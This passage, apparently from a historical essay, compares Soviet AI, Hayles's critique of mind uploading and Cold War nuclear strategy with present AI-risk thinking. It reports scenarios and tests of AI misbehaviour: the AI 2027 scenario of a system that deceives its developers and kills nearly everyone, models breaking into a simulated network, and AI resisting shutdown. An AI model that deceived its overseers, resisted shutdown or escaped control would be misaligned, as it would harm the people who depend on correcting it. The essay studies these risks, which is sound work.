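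They gave two main reasons. Computers could only rearrange existing patterns and could not create something new, as people could. And human thought was social, the product of generations of people living and working together, so nobody could reproduce it by copying a single brain. The writer Anatoly Dneprov made a related point in a 1961 story, where 1,400 young mathematicians sit in a stadium and pass each other zeros and ones according to fixed rules. Afterwards they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, though none of them had understood the task. Dneprov concluded that a machine doesn't think either. The American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument in 1980, now known as the Chinese room.

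The stadium argument is a respectable argument about understanding, though philosophers still dispute it. It has no bearing on what a machine can do. The stadium did produce the translation, and if it ran a railway, it could cause a crash without understanding trains.

The title of Kirtchik's article asks whether a machine that cannot think can control, and the Soviet researchers thought it could help. Dmitry Pospelov, Germogen's namesake, worked on what he called situational management for systems such as a seaport or a city, where no formula can capture the purpose of the whole and some of the parts are people with wills of their own. He thought Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver treated thinking as finding a way through a maze that someone else had drawn. His machine was supposed to draw the maze itself, using rough everyday terms such as "quite far" and "very close". In the 1980s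 Germogen Pospelov's project Granite tried to connect the ministries' separate systems using such verbal descriptions instead of tables of coefficients like the one for coal and electricity.

Dmitry Pospelov and a colleague wrote a popular book, *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*, about systems that coordinate themselves through local contacts. Kirtchik calls this vision of society "potentially subversive" in a state that ran on central commands. But she also points out that the researchers aimed to model and control behavior and offered managers new tools for doing so. Ekaterina Babintseva's *Rules of creative thinking* shows a similar combination in Soviet psychology. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists studied how to teach people to reason independently because they believed the state needed a workforce that could build and run computers.

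Kirtchik disagrees with Gerovitch about why Soviet AI differed from American AI. In a later essay, Gerovitch pointed to national culture, saying that Americans prized freedom of choice and Russians prized creativity. Kirtchik thinks this is misleading because Soviet writers contrasted creativity with mechanical views of the mind, not with choice. She gives more weight to Marxist philosophy and the problems of a centrally managed economy. Her result depends somewhat on whom she counts. She studied the people at the Academy who used the label AI, a group that left out Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose theory of statistical learning later became known worldwide. A CIA survey of Soviet AI research did include pattern recognition and machine learning, and with those fields added, Soviet AI looks rather less distinctive.

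### The cybernetics gap

American officials took Soviet cybernetics more seriously than the Soviet finance minister did. The CIA set up a special branch to study it. On 15 October 1962 the head of its task force, John Ford, was briefing Robert Kennedy and other officials at McNamara's house when news of the Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, the president's assistant Arthur Schlesinger wrote that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". An Air Force commander later warned that the Soviets might impose a cybernetic system on the United States from a command center in Moscow.

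Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), also by Gerovitch, compares these fears with the actual state of Soviet computing. CIA analysts identified 350 Soviet computer centers that might become nodes of a national network. Few of the centers had more than one computer, and none belonged to a network. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, convened a panel that included Arrow and Simon, and Simon later recalled that they had dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story". Wiesner went to see for himself in 1964, and the only modern automated factory he could find was one that bottled champagne.

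The analysts had mistaken the enthusiasts' promises for government policy. American officials pictured the enemy as one great feedback system run from a single room, which is an excellent example of the closed-world thinking Edwards describes. Gerovitch also suggests that the scare helped AI, since the Pentagon's research agency began funding the field lavishly in 1963. The evidence for that is circumstantial. Licklider, who gave out the money, was close to Wiesner and had worked with members of the panel. But he had wanted interactive computers for years, and the panel had advised that there was no threat.

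The Soviet case shows that militarism shaped computing outside the United States too. Soviet generals paid for the first big computers, just as American ones did, and three military specialists made cybernetics respectable. The armed forces also kept the best networks to themselves. But the wish to see a whole country on one screen doesn't have to come from air defense. Glushkov wanted it in order to supply factories, and he drew on a socialist tradition of planning that was older than the computer. In Chile, civilians built the network and soldiers shut it down.

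This doesn't contradict Edwards's account of the United States, but it makes the danger he describes more general. Any government that wants to direct many people will find uses for such a system, whether or not it has an enemy abroad. Its success may depend on the people whose cooperation it needs. Soviet managers padded their figures and ministries hoarded their data, mostly for selfish reasons, and this ruined the best-funded attempt to manage a nation's economy through one network.

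## How do histories of the posthuman read mind uploading and superintelligence?

In 1986 the American roboticist Hans Moravec published a scheme for reproducing human thought by copying a single brain, which Soviet AI researchers thought impossible. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles read a later version of the scheme and wrote a history of how anyone came to find it plausible. She argues that after the Second World War scientists learned to think of information as separate from matter, and then to think of people as information. She calls the resulting view of the person posthuman. Her history explains a good deal about the hope of living on in a machine, but much less about the danger from a machine more capable than people.

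### Moravec's operation

Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, puts the reader in an operating room, fully awake, with a robot surgeon and an empty computer. The operation goes as follows:

1. The surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that models its behavior.
2. Fine connections give the program the same inputs as the neurons.
3. The patient presses a button that switches the program in and the neurons out, and presses it again to compare.
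4. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent and removes the neurons.
5. The surgeon repeats this, clump by clump, until the whole brain is gone.

The computer then goes into a new body, "in the style, color and material of your choice." Moravec considers the objection that this produces a copy and kills the patient. He answers that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that the rest is "mere jelly". He compares himself to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message no matter how many books it appears in. But he adds that copies that live apart become different people, and that killing one after a year would be murder.

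Hayles (1999) opens *How We Became Posthuman* with the uploading operation from Moravec's *Mind Children*, which struck her as a nightmare when she read it. Her retelling is a little unfair. She has the surgeon puree the brain in a "cranial liposuction" and the patient wake up in the computer. In the 1986 essay, and in the version that *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* summarizes, the patient is awake throughout. This is the most persuasive part of Moravec's case, because it leaves no obvious moment at which the person dies. But the patient can't establish that nothing has changed by pressing the button that switches between the neurons and the program, because a program that reproduced every output of the neurons would make the patient say so either way.

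### How information "lost its body"

Hayles looks for the origin of Moravec's idea in the Macy conferences, meetings on cybernetics that the Josiah Macy Foundation sponsored between 1946 and 1953. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and Wiener, von Neumann and Bateson took part. Speakers sketched a few ideas instead of reading finished papers, and then everyone argued. Hayles thinks this format helped turn technical terms into metaphors. For example, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, used "information" to mean a quantity calculated from probabilities, and Bateson borrowed the word to talk about initiation rituals.

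Shannon's measure, from 1948, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible message and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. H is in bits. If 32 horses are equally likely to be somebody's choice, the formula gives 5 bits, and the bettor can indeed name any horse by answering five yes-or-no questions. When some messages are likelier than others, H is smaller, as two coins show.

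| | Heads: p × (−log₂ p) | Tails: p × (−log₂ p) | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Coin that lands heads 90% of the time | 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 | 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332 | about 0.47 bits |

Tails on the second coin carries 3.3 bits of information, but it rarely happens. Recording 1,000 tosses of the fair coin takes about 1,000 binary digits, while a long record of the second coin can be compressed to less than half as many digits per toss.

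The formula does not depend on what the message means or what carries it. Tails could stand for a declaration of war, and H would still be 0.47 bits. H would also be the same for a voltage on a wire with the same odds, or for a nerve cell with a one-in-ten chance of firing at any moment. People could therefore easily take this quantity for what minds are made of. If a nerve cell and a telephone line carry the same thing, presumably one could pass its contents to the other.

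The weak point is that Shannon's measure applies only after someone has decided which differences count. With a coin, the side facing up counts, not the temperature of the metal. Nobody had made that decision for a brain, where the pattern of firing might be enough, or hormones and the rest of the body might matter too. Shannon himself was careful about this. In 1951, after a talk on communication in groups, he told the speaker he did not see "too close a connection" with the engineers' concept.

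The British researcher Donald MacKay offered the Macy group an alternative that included meaning by measuring how much a message changed the receiver's mind. Hayles gives the example of "It's raining", which is news in a windowless office but not on a street corner in a downpour. The example isn't quite fair to Shannon, whose formula also gives almost zero if the probabilities are those of someone standing in the rain. But someone has to choose whose probabilities to put into the formula. MacKay's version wasn't adopted because nobody around 1950 could measure changes in a mind. Hayles therefore considers the outcome reasonable for engineers, though not inevitable.

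McCulloch did something similar with the brain. He and Walter Pitts modelled a neuron as a switch that fires when its excitation exceeds its inhibition by a set threshold. A neuron with two inputs can stand for "A and B" if it needs both to be active to fire, or "A or B" if it needs only one. McCulloch went from such circuits to claims about human thought, a habit that Edwards calls cyborg discourse. In 1947 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber objected that a robot might do everything the nervous system does and still use different methods. McCulloch answered that his theory was general enough to fit both. Hayles sides with Teuber, because a theory that leaves out the differences between a brain and a robot can't show that the differences don't matter.

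### The self as owner

Hayles also objects that uploading continues a much older ideal. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson found in Hobbes and Locke an individual who is "the proprietor of his own person" and owes society nothing for it. This individual's body is a possession. The ideal can seem universal because it leaves out sex, race and every other bodily difference. As Hayles sees it, Moravec's scheme lets the owner replace his body with something better and never die. Her nightmare is a culture of people who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories".

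Moravec's choice of colors fits this charge closely, but other parts of his essay don't. He expects uploaded people to merge their memories with one another, and eventually with dolphins and elephants, until "larger, communal egos" replace the individual. A person who merged into a communal ego would no longer own much as an individual. In *Cyborgs, Selfish Genes, Moral machines*, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier makes a related point about the transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically augment humanity. Taillandier accepts that people commonly call their outlook liberal, but finds that it also has ties to traditions that challenge older ideas of the human.

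The chronology also poses a problem for Hayles. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* traces modern transhumanism to British socialists of the 1920s. In 1929 the Marxist crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined people who would live for 60 to 120 years in a "larval" state, devoted to dancing, poetry and lovemaking, before engineers grafted new senses and limbs onto them. Bernal wanted to abolish capitalism, and he wrote 19 years before Shannon defined information. So the wish to replace the human body did not require private property or information theory. Hayles could reply that Bernal only replaced parts of the body, whereas Moravec thought a person did not need any particular body, which is a stranger idea and does seem to depend on something like Shannon's concept of information.

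### Hayles on machine cognition

In 1999 Hayles expected human and machine intelligence to remain distinct, because evolution had shaped human bodies and machines didn't share that history. She expected machines to replace people at some tasks, but thought the changes would be moderate rather than apocalyptic. The difference in history doesn't imply moderate change, since a capable machine without a human history might be harder to predict than a person.

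Hayles was also suspicious of the demand for human control. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had insisted that people must not hand over judgment to computers. Hayles saw this as an attempt to defend the old liberal idea of the self, and answered that the conscious mind had never really been in control. She may be right about the mind, but that doesn't settle whether people need to control machines. For example, bus passengers still need the driver to be able to brake, even though nobody consciously controls their own heartbeat.

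Hayles (2025), in *Bacteria to AI*, includes some AI systems among the world's "cognizers", alongside people and other living things. In one chapter title, she credits GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with a "leap from correlation to causality". According to BSLS's *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, a review for a society of literature and science scholars, she now argues against anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are separate from and superior to the rest of nature. In 1999 she was defending human bodies against people who equated them with machines, and now she asks readers to make room for machines that think in their own way. This isn't a reversal, because she had always held that thinking depends on the body that does it, and a computer is a kind of body. Since she still holds this, uploading looks no more plausible on her new view than on her old one.

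Hayles's new book also discusses machines beyond human control. Her short piece about one of its pages, *N. Katherine Hayles's Bacteria to AI* (2025), describes the environmentalist James Lovelock's vision of machines "entirely free of human commands" that are nevertheless eager to enlist people in keeping the Earth cool. She calls the vision utopian. It depends on the machines having the goal of keeping the Earth cool, finding people useful for that purpose, and still doing both after they have rewritten their own code. Safety researchers doubt that anyone can guarantee these conditions.

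### From hope to existential threat

Taillandier's *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) explains how people who longed for the posthuman came to fear it. In her American sources, she found different liberal ideas of how the future would come about. Some writers relied on individuals free to remake themselves, some on the market, and some on rationally adding up everyone's long-term interests.

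The extropians, a group that formed around a magazine and a mailing list in the late 1980s, were the market's most enthusiastic supporters. Their founder, Max More, drew on Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and hoped that people would "break out of the human chrysalis" without help from governments. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher from the same circle, helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and published a paper on existential risks in 2002. Bell and Taillandier show why Bostrom, unlike the extropians, wanted states to coordinate under the guidance of experts. Societies had learned to cope with wars and natural disasters by trial and error, but an accident that destroyed the species would leave nobody to learn from it. The market also wouldn't pay for protection that mostly benefited people not yet born.

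Bostrom still hoped for a posthuman future, and a catastrophe seemed so terrible to him partly because it would cut that future off. The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for IEET, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded, nevertheless found this way of thinking about risk "un-transhumanist in spirit". Other critics think the posthuman future is the real goal. Gleiberman describes a strategy of turning transhumanist optimism into talk of safety while continuing to promote the same technologies. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* criticizes even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that AI could soon cause human extinction, on these grounds. According to the article, they ultimately want a superintelligence they can control, and the utopia it would build would almost certainly end our species too.

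If these critics are right, people should think hard about whom they allow to plan the distant future. But someone who wants a superintelligence for bad reasons may still be right that people couldn't control it.

### A danger without uploads

Moravec expected machines to become intelligent without uploading. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) used the retina to estimate the computing power this would take. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, each carrying about ten results a second, and a computer needed at least 100 instructions to match one result, or a billion instructions a second in total. He assumed that the whole brain would need 10,000 times as much, or 10 trillion instructions a second, and expected a supercomputer to reach this speed in a little over 20 years. He saw uploading as a way for people to keep up with "ultra-intelligent machines" afterwards, instead of listening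 to them describe their discoveries in baby talk.

For the software, Moravec relied mainly on robots that had to see and move. He thought that programs that only reasoned had no common sense, and that a medical program given the symptoms of a broken car would probably prescribe an antibiotic. Hayles chose him as her main example of disembodied thinking, but he expected machine intelligence to develop in bodies.

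The argument that a superintelligence could escape human control depends on what the system does, not on whether it is conscious or contains a copy of anyone. Teuber's objection even supports the argument, because a machine that works nothing like a brain can still get the same results. The OpenAI models that broke into AISI's simulated network had no eyes, hands or evolutionary history.

Hayles's critique applies to everyone who hopes to survive as software. It also applies to those who count future digital people among the benefits of AI, since they assume that a program can be a person. It raises doubts about one of Bostrom's two routes to superintelligence, simulating human brains, but not about the other, engineering AI directly.

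Hayles's principle that embodiment "can be destroyed, but it cannot be replicated" may hold for a person or an animal, but it is wrong for AI. A trained neural network is a table of numbers, and anyone with the table and suitable chips can run it again somewhere else. Moravec wrote of uploaded people that with enough copies, "permanent death would be very unlikely." Copies would also make a dangerous program harder to shut down. Still, Hayles is right that every copy needs a physical medium, so people can at least look for the chips and cut off the power.

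Hayles's best reply is that the picture of mind she criticizes still determines what counts as intelligence. She traces this to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge sees only typed answers, and objects that the game made intelligence a matter of manipulating symbols rather than of living in the world. Like Turing's game, the usual definition of superintelligence counts only performance, and typed answers are still among the easiest performances to test. This is a good reason to be wary of phrases like "human-level", and it may help explain why computers passed difficult exams before robots could clean a bathroom. But people who want to know how dangerous a system is can do without the word "intelligence". They can ask whether it can find a flaw in a network or talk an employee into revealing a password, both of which can be done by typing.

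## Are AI-risk strategists the heirs of Cold War nuclear strategists?

Today's AI-risk strategists, the people who advise states and companies on how to avoid an AI catastrophe, have inherited much of their method and some of their institutional ties from the American nuclear strategists of the 1950s. Researchers can test whether a machine can talk an employee into revealing a password, but not how governments would behave in the last months before superintelligence, because nobody has been through such a period. The nuclear strategists had the same difficulty with nuclear war. However, many people who write about AI risk want to stop the technology, and the leading nuclear strategists never wanted to stop the bomb.

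### How Kahn built a scenario

Herman Kahn joined RAND as a physicist in the late 1940s, worked on the hydrogen bomb, and became the best-known nuclear strategist in America. The main study of him, Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* (2005), portrays him as a performer, according to Edmund Levin's review *Nuclear Philosopher* (Washington Examiner, 2005). Kahn weighed some 300 pounds, gave three-day briefings full of jokes, and wandered in front of the projector so that his charts appeared on his stomach. The briefings grew into his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960).

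Kahn was attacking the policy of massive retaliation, under which the United States threatened an all-out nuclear strike in answer to any major provocation. His reasoning typically went like this:

1. Nobody has fought a thermonuclear war, so neither generals nor history books can say how one would go.
2. The strategist invents a case. Suppose the Soviet army attacks Western Europe, and the president has to decide whether to destroy the Soviet Union and lose most American cities in return.
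3. He attaches numbers. Kahn's table of "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States" runs from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century.
4. He uses the numbers to compare policies. If shelters would cut the deaths from 40 million to 20 million, they are worth a great deal of money.
5. Officials have to plan for something, so they adopt his categories, and he becomes the expert.

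The third step is the weakest. Ghamari-Tabrizi thinks it was foolish to play down the scientific uncertainties of nuclear war, and worse to brush aside its morality. Levin finds this unfair. Kahn admitted "chilling uncertainties", offered his scenarios as aids to the imagination rather than predictions, and wanted the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But admitting uncertainty did not make his estimates accurate. His recovery times left out nuclear winter because he didn't know about it. Scientists did not calculate until the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities might block the sun and ruin harvests.

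A scenario's outcome can also depend on who runs it. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that when RAND's mathematicians and social scientists used political-military games to study nuclear war in the early 1950s, the mathematicians launched their weapons quickly and the social scientists held back. Yet invented scenarios can predict real events. War on the Rocks describes the Sigma games of 1962 to 1967, whose players included the national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In those games, the United States repeatedly failed to bomb the Viet Cong into submission or to control the escalation. The war went much the same way, so a good forecast evidently didn't guarantee influence.

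### Jargon and consulting fees

In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), Carol Cohn studied the strategists' language by spending time among them. In 1984 she attended a summer workshop on nuclear weapons with 47 other college teachers, then stayed for a year at the host university's center for arms control. She liked many of the men she met there and wondered how they could talk so calmly about nuclear war. They called a bomb "clean" if it released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Government estimates of the deaths from a "surgically clean" strike on enemy missiles ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

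Cohn learned the nuclear strategists' acronyms, found them fun to use, and noticed that she was becoming less afraid of nuclear war. She attributed this to the language, which describes nuclear war from the point of view of the people who use the weapons. Planners can use it to discuss how to keep communications working in a "nuclear environment", but it has no terms for what a burned survivor sees.

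Her evidence comes from a single center and can't show that the language changed any decision. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, confirms part of it from her own career in the field. She got so used to the jargon that she caught herself losing patience with outsiders who recoiled from it. She also insists that the vast majority of her colleagues want to prevent nuclear war.

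Cohn noticed a habit of reasoning that matters more for AI than the euphemisms do. Since planners couldn't be sure what the Soviets intended, they planned as if the Soviets would use everything they had, and then came to believe that they would. They could be badly wrong even about what the Soviets had. According to Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* (2005), officials told President Kennedy in 1961 that the Soviet Union might have 1,000 intercontinental missiles ready, when it actually had four.

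*Strange Stability* (Wilson, 2025) focuses more on who paid the experts, and has chapters called "Concealing Conflicts" and "Performing Opposition". Wilson studies the scientists who promoted "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side would strike first even in a crisis, because the other's hidden or hardened missiles would survive to hit back. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), that strategists were recommending protected missiles before they had a theory of stability to justify them. He also found that the scientists, usually described as independent thinkers who restrained the military, represented powerful institutions, including weapons contractors, and always argued for more research and development. They dismissed disarmament on the grounds that nobody could verify it and the first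 country to rearm would gain a huge advantage.

Wilson says only that this argument was convenient for the scientists' employers, and the evidence supports no more than that. A country that cheated on disarmament really would have had an advantage. RAND's experts also didn't always say what suited the client. Kahn campaigned for fallout shelters even though RAND, according to the critic Louis Menand, quoted in Daily Kos, was wary of civil defense because money spent on shelters wouldn't go to the Air Force.

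### AI 2027 and probabilities of doom

The best-known scenario in AI-risk writing is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its progress on algorithms by 50 percent, and by September 2027 they are making a year's worth of progress every week. Staff find signs that their best system is deceiving them, and a committee must decide whether to keep going. In one ending the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 its AI kills nearly everyone. In the other it slows down, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors prepared by running about 25 tabletop exercises, which are closely related to RAND's games.

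This is Kahn's method, including the numbers and the choice between policies. Unlike Kahn's scenarios, *AI 2027* gives dates, so readers can compare it with events as they happen. Researchers can also check some of its assumptions by testing what current models can do, as AISI did with its simulated network. Cold War engineers could also test a bomb or a missile, but not how a president would behave in a nuclear crisis. The committee vote in *AI 2027* is invented, as are the decisions in Kahn's wars.

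Cohn's complaint about euphemism mostly doesn't apply to AI-risk writers, who talk bluntly about extinction and count themselves among the victims. Their favorite number is "p(doom)" (probability of doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. Nuclear experts made similar estimates. According to the same Times Higher Education review, former Defense Secretary William Perry put the chance of a nuclear detonation on American soil within ten years at 50 percent. He made that estimate in or before 2005, and no such detonation has happened. If the risk had stayed at Perry's level, the chance of getting through two decades without one would have been one in four, so the lack of a detonation is evidence against his estimate but doesn't refute it. An estimate of human extinction is even harder to check, because nobody could confirm it if it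 happened.

Such numbers are more useful for comparing choices. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials racing a rival might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI. If three countries each took an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The 10 percent is an assumption, like Kahn's recovery times, but the calculation shows how quickly separate risks add up.

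RAND itself has become more careful about numbers. When RAND (2024) assessed AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes, it set out to estimate likelihoods only "where feasible".

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites Kahn by name and takes his phrase "thinking about the unthinkable" as its model. Its main proposal adapts mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The authors call their version mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and explain it as follows:

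1. One state starts a project that could give it superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals expect to lose either way. If the state loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them.
3. The rivals sabotage the project. They start with spying and secret tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the datacenter or threaten other targets.
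4. The state can't do much to protect itself. An underground datacenter could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders or hackers could still damage it.
5. Since the state can foresee all this, it holds back.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff already exists, but that states need to maintain it. They want governments to make clear how they would respond to different provocations, build large datacenters far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists, and allow inspections. AI systems might do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site follows the rules.

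| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it destroys | Cities and most of their people | Ideally, only the project |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | Datacenters |

The difference in timing is a serious problem for the analogy. Wilson's scientists called a situation stable if nobody had a reason to strike first, whereas MAIM works only if states are ready to strike first, in peacetime, against a country that may have nuclear weapons. Those states would also have to judge how close a rival's research was to superintelligence. That is much vaguer than whether a missile has been launched, although NORAD once mistook a training tape for a launch.

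Secrecy is another difficulty. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends covert sabotage partly because training runs are so unpredictable that the damage can pass for an ordinary fault. But a state that doesn't know it was attacked won't learn to hold back. The paper's answer is that everyone should know in general that rivals are ready to sabotage. In an excerpt from his book, Wilson traces the idea of deterrence to criminology, which lawyers such as Senator Brien McMahon brought into the nuclear debate in the early 1950s. The eighteenth-century reformer Cesare Beccaria had argued that swift and certain punishment deters criminals better than severe punishment. By that standard MAIM is rather weak, since an ambitious government could hope that its rivals won't notice in time or won't dare to act.

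*Superintelligence Strategy* also dismisses a voluntary halt to AI development, partly because nobody could verify it. Wilson's scientists made the same objection to disarmament. Yet the paper relies on inspections and AI verifiers to keep its standoff stable, and if those work, they would help to police a halt too. Hendrycks and his colleagues can reply that treaties fail without a threat of force behind them, but that supports enforcing a halt rather than ruling one out as impossible.

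### Who pays and who advises

AI-risk strategists work in institutions similar to those of Cold War nuclear strategists, but the likeness is uneven. RAND still advises the government on catastrophe, and its staff includes Edward Geist, a historian of nuclear strategy who has argued against the whole idea of superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* would also look familiar to Wilson because of who wrote it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google and chaired a US government commission on AI and national security. Alexandr Wang, when the paper appeared, headed Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and worked for the Pentagon. Unlike the arrangements Wilson found in the archives, these connections were public.

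AI-risk strategists also have patrons that Kahn's generation didn't. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* reports that longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of future generations, have attracted many millions of dollars from philanthropists. It says they played a key role in President Biden's October 2022 decision to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Other observers attribute the decision to ordinary protectionism and hostility to China, and both explanations may be partly true.

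Few AI-risk strategists were Cold War nuclear strategists. Kahn died in 1983, and only a handful of figures, such as Daniel Holz, now connect nuclear physics to AI risk. Shapira, who interviewed Holz, reports that he chairs the committee that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of nuclear danger, and founded the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Lab.

Wilson told the Harvard Gazette he had a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential experts of the kind he studied. J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology policy, goes further in *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay on Wilson's book. He thinks "safety" and "alignment" may be terms like "stability", vague enough to mean whatever an expert needs at the moment. He retells Wilson's story of the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, whose 1968 Scientific American article opposing missile defenses made them models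 of the independent critic. The draft they first submitted had supported those defenses, and both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

Matias advises readers to ask who profits from an insider's warning, and to be suspicious when experts direct attention to speculative harms instead of visible ones. He applies the first rule to himself, admitting that his own call for independent testing of AI is partly a request for stable jobs. His second rule is less reliable. In 1960 a nuclear war between the superpowers was a speculative harm, and people were right to worry about it. A vague word can also become more precise. For example, researchers with different funders can check whether a model resists shutdown in a particular test.

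### Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the day after

In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement, organized by Hendrycks's center, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected to the comparison in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), arguing that it revives the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moves in the nuclear arms race. According to CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, which prints the opening of their article, they would rather compare AI to nuclear winter, whose effects spread through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways. Their examples of AI's effects are disinformation, polarization and fake media that wear down democracy.

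This is a good model for damage that builds up unintentionally, but a poor one for a machine that works against the people trying to stop it, because smoke doesn't adapt to countermeasures. Kahn would have shared their dislike of all-or-nothing thinking, since that was his complaint about massive retaliation. But his alternative was to plan for smaller nuclear wars, so rejecting all-or-nothing thinking doesn't necessarily lead to a safer policy.

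Steve Fuller, the sociologist who found Bostrom's idea of existential risk un-transhumanist, prefers Kahn to Bostrom. In a 2016 essay for IEET, he argues that humanity is too weak to build a weapon that kills everyone and so resourceful that it will recover from its mistakes. He likes Kahn's question about which technologies people would need the day after a war that killed a quarter or half of them, because the answers can be useful even if the war never comes. He gives the internet as an example. Fuller's optimism about disaster also comes from Kahn, whose scenarios he credited in a 2015 IEET essay with encouraging racially mixed marriages and accessible buildings.

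The plan works only if the survivors can rebuild afterwards. They can start to do so after a nuclear war, because the war is over once the missiles are gone, but an AI that had defeated every attempt to stop it would still be there. Fuller doesn't consider this case, because he simply asserts that people can't create anything so dangerous. He also says that the Cold War "succeeded on its own terms", much as Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005) says that the balance of terror worked. The balance did hold, but a single Cold War without a nuclear exchange could be the result of either a safe system or luck.

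In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that they often use that history in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, can help to state exactly where AI differs, and past failures can serve as warnings. One such failure was the Baruch Plan, the 1946 United States proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Because governments seriously discussed such a plan, equally bold proposals for AI are easier to raise.

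Hatz is right that we can learn from the ways a comparison fails. This also applies to MAIM, which is more useful for working out what a standoff over AI would require than for describing an existing one. But her review can't show that we learn more from nuclear history than we would from the history of aviation or medicine, because she selected only works that use the nuclear comparison.

### Wanting it stopped

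Thousands of warheads existed and could have killed hundreds of millions of people, regardless of Kahn's jokes and the physicists' consulting fees. The strategists were often wrong about details, such as the number of Soviet missiles, but the danger they worked on was real. So saying that AI-risk strategists sound like Kahn doesn't refute them, but it doesn't support them either. The bomb had destroyed two cities before Kahn wrote about it, whereas the case that superintelligence is dangerous has to rest on evidence about machines that are not yet superintelligent.

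AI-risk strategists resemble Cold War nuclear strategists least in the policies they propose. Kahn wanted shelters, limited options and a promise not to strike first, and he didn't propose abolishing the bomb. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their predecessors in the nuclear debate are the advocates of disarmament, whom Wilson's scientists put a lot of effort into calling utopian. Wilson's explanation, which rests on financial interest, also fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, since a halt would cost the AI industry a fortune, though campaigners can gain donations and attention.

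His explanation fits some AI companies better. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Matias's list of parallels between the two eras includes the claim that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society. The claim may be true, since nobody can test safeguards for a kind of system that doesn't exist, but a company that wanted to build the system would say the same thing.

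Advocates of a halt still have to answer the old objection about verification. According to one study Hatz reviews, verification is manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips, as nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium. According to another, chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and controls on them may no longer be enough once somebody releases a trained model.

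## Did the people in these histories warn that machines might escape control?

Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing both warned that machines might escape human control before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In 1951 Turing said that a thinking machine might think better than people do. He thought that the species would "feel greatly humbled" even if people kept such machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moments. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks 2019) quotes the passage. The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, made the argument more precise in the 1960s. Others, including Arthur Samuel of IBM, thought there was nothing to fear.

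### Wiener and the checkers program

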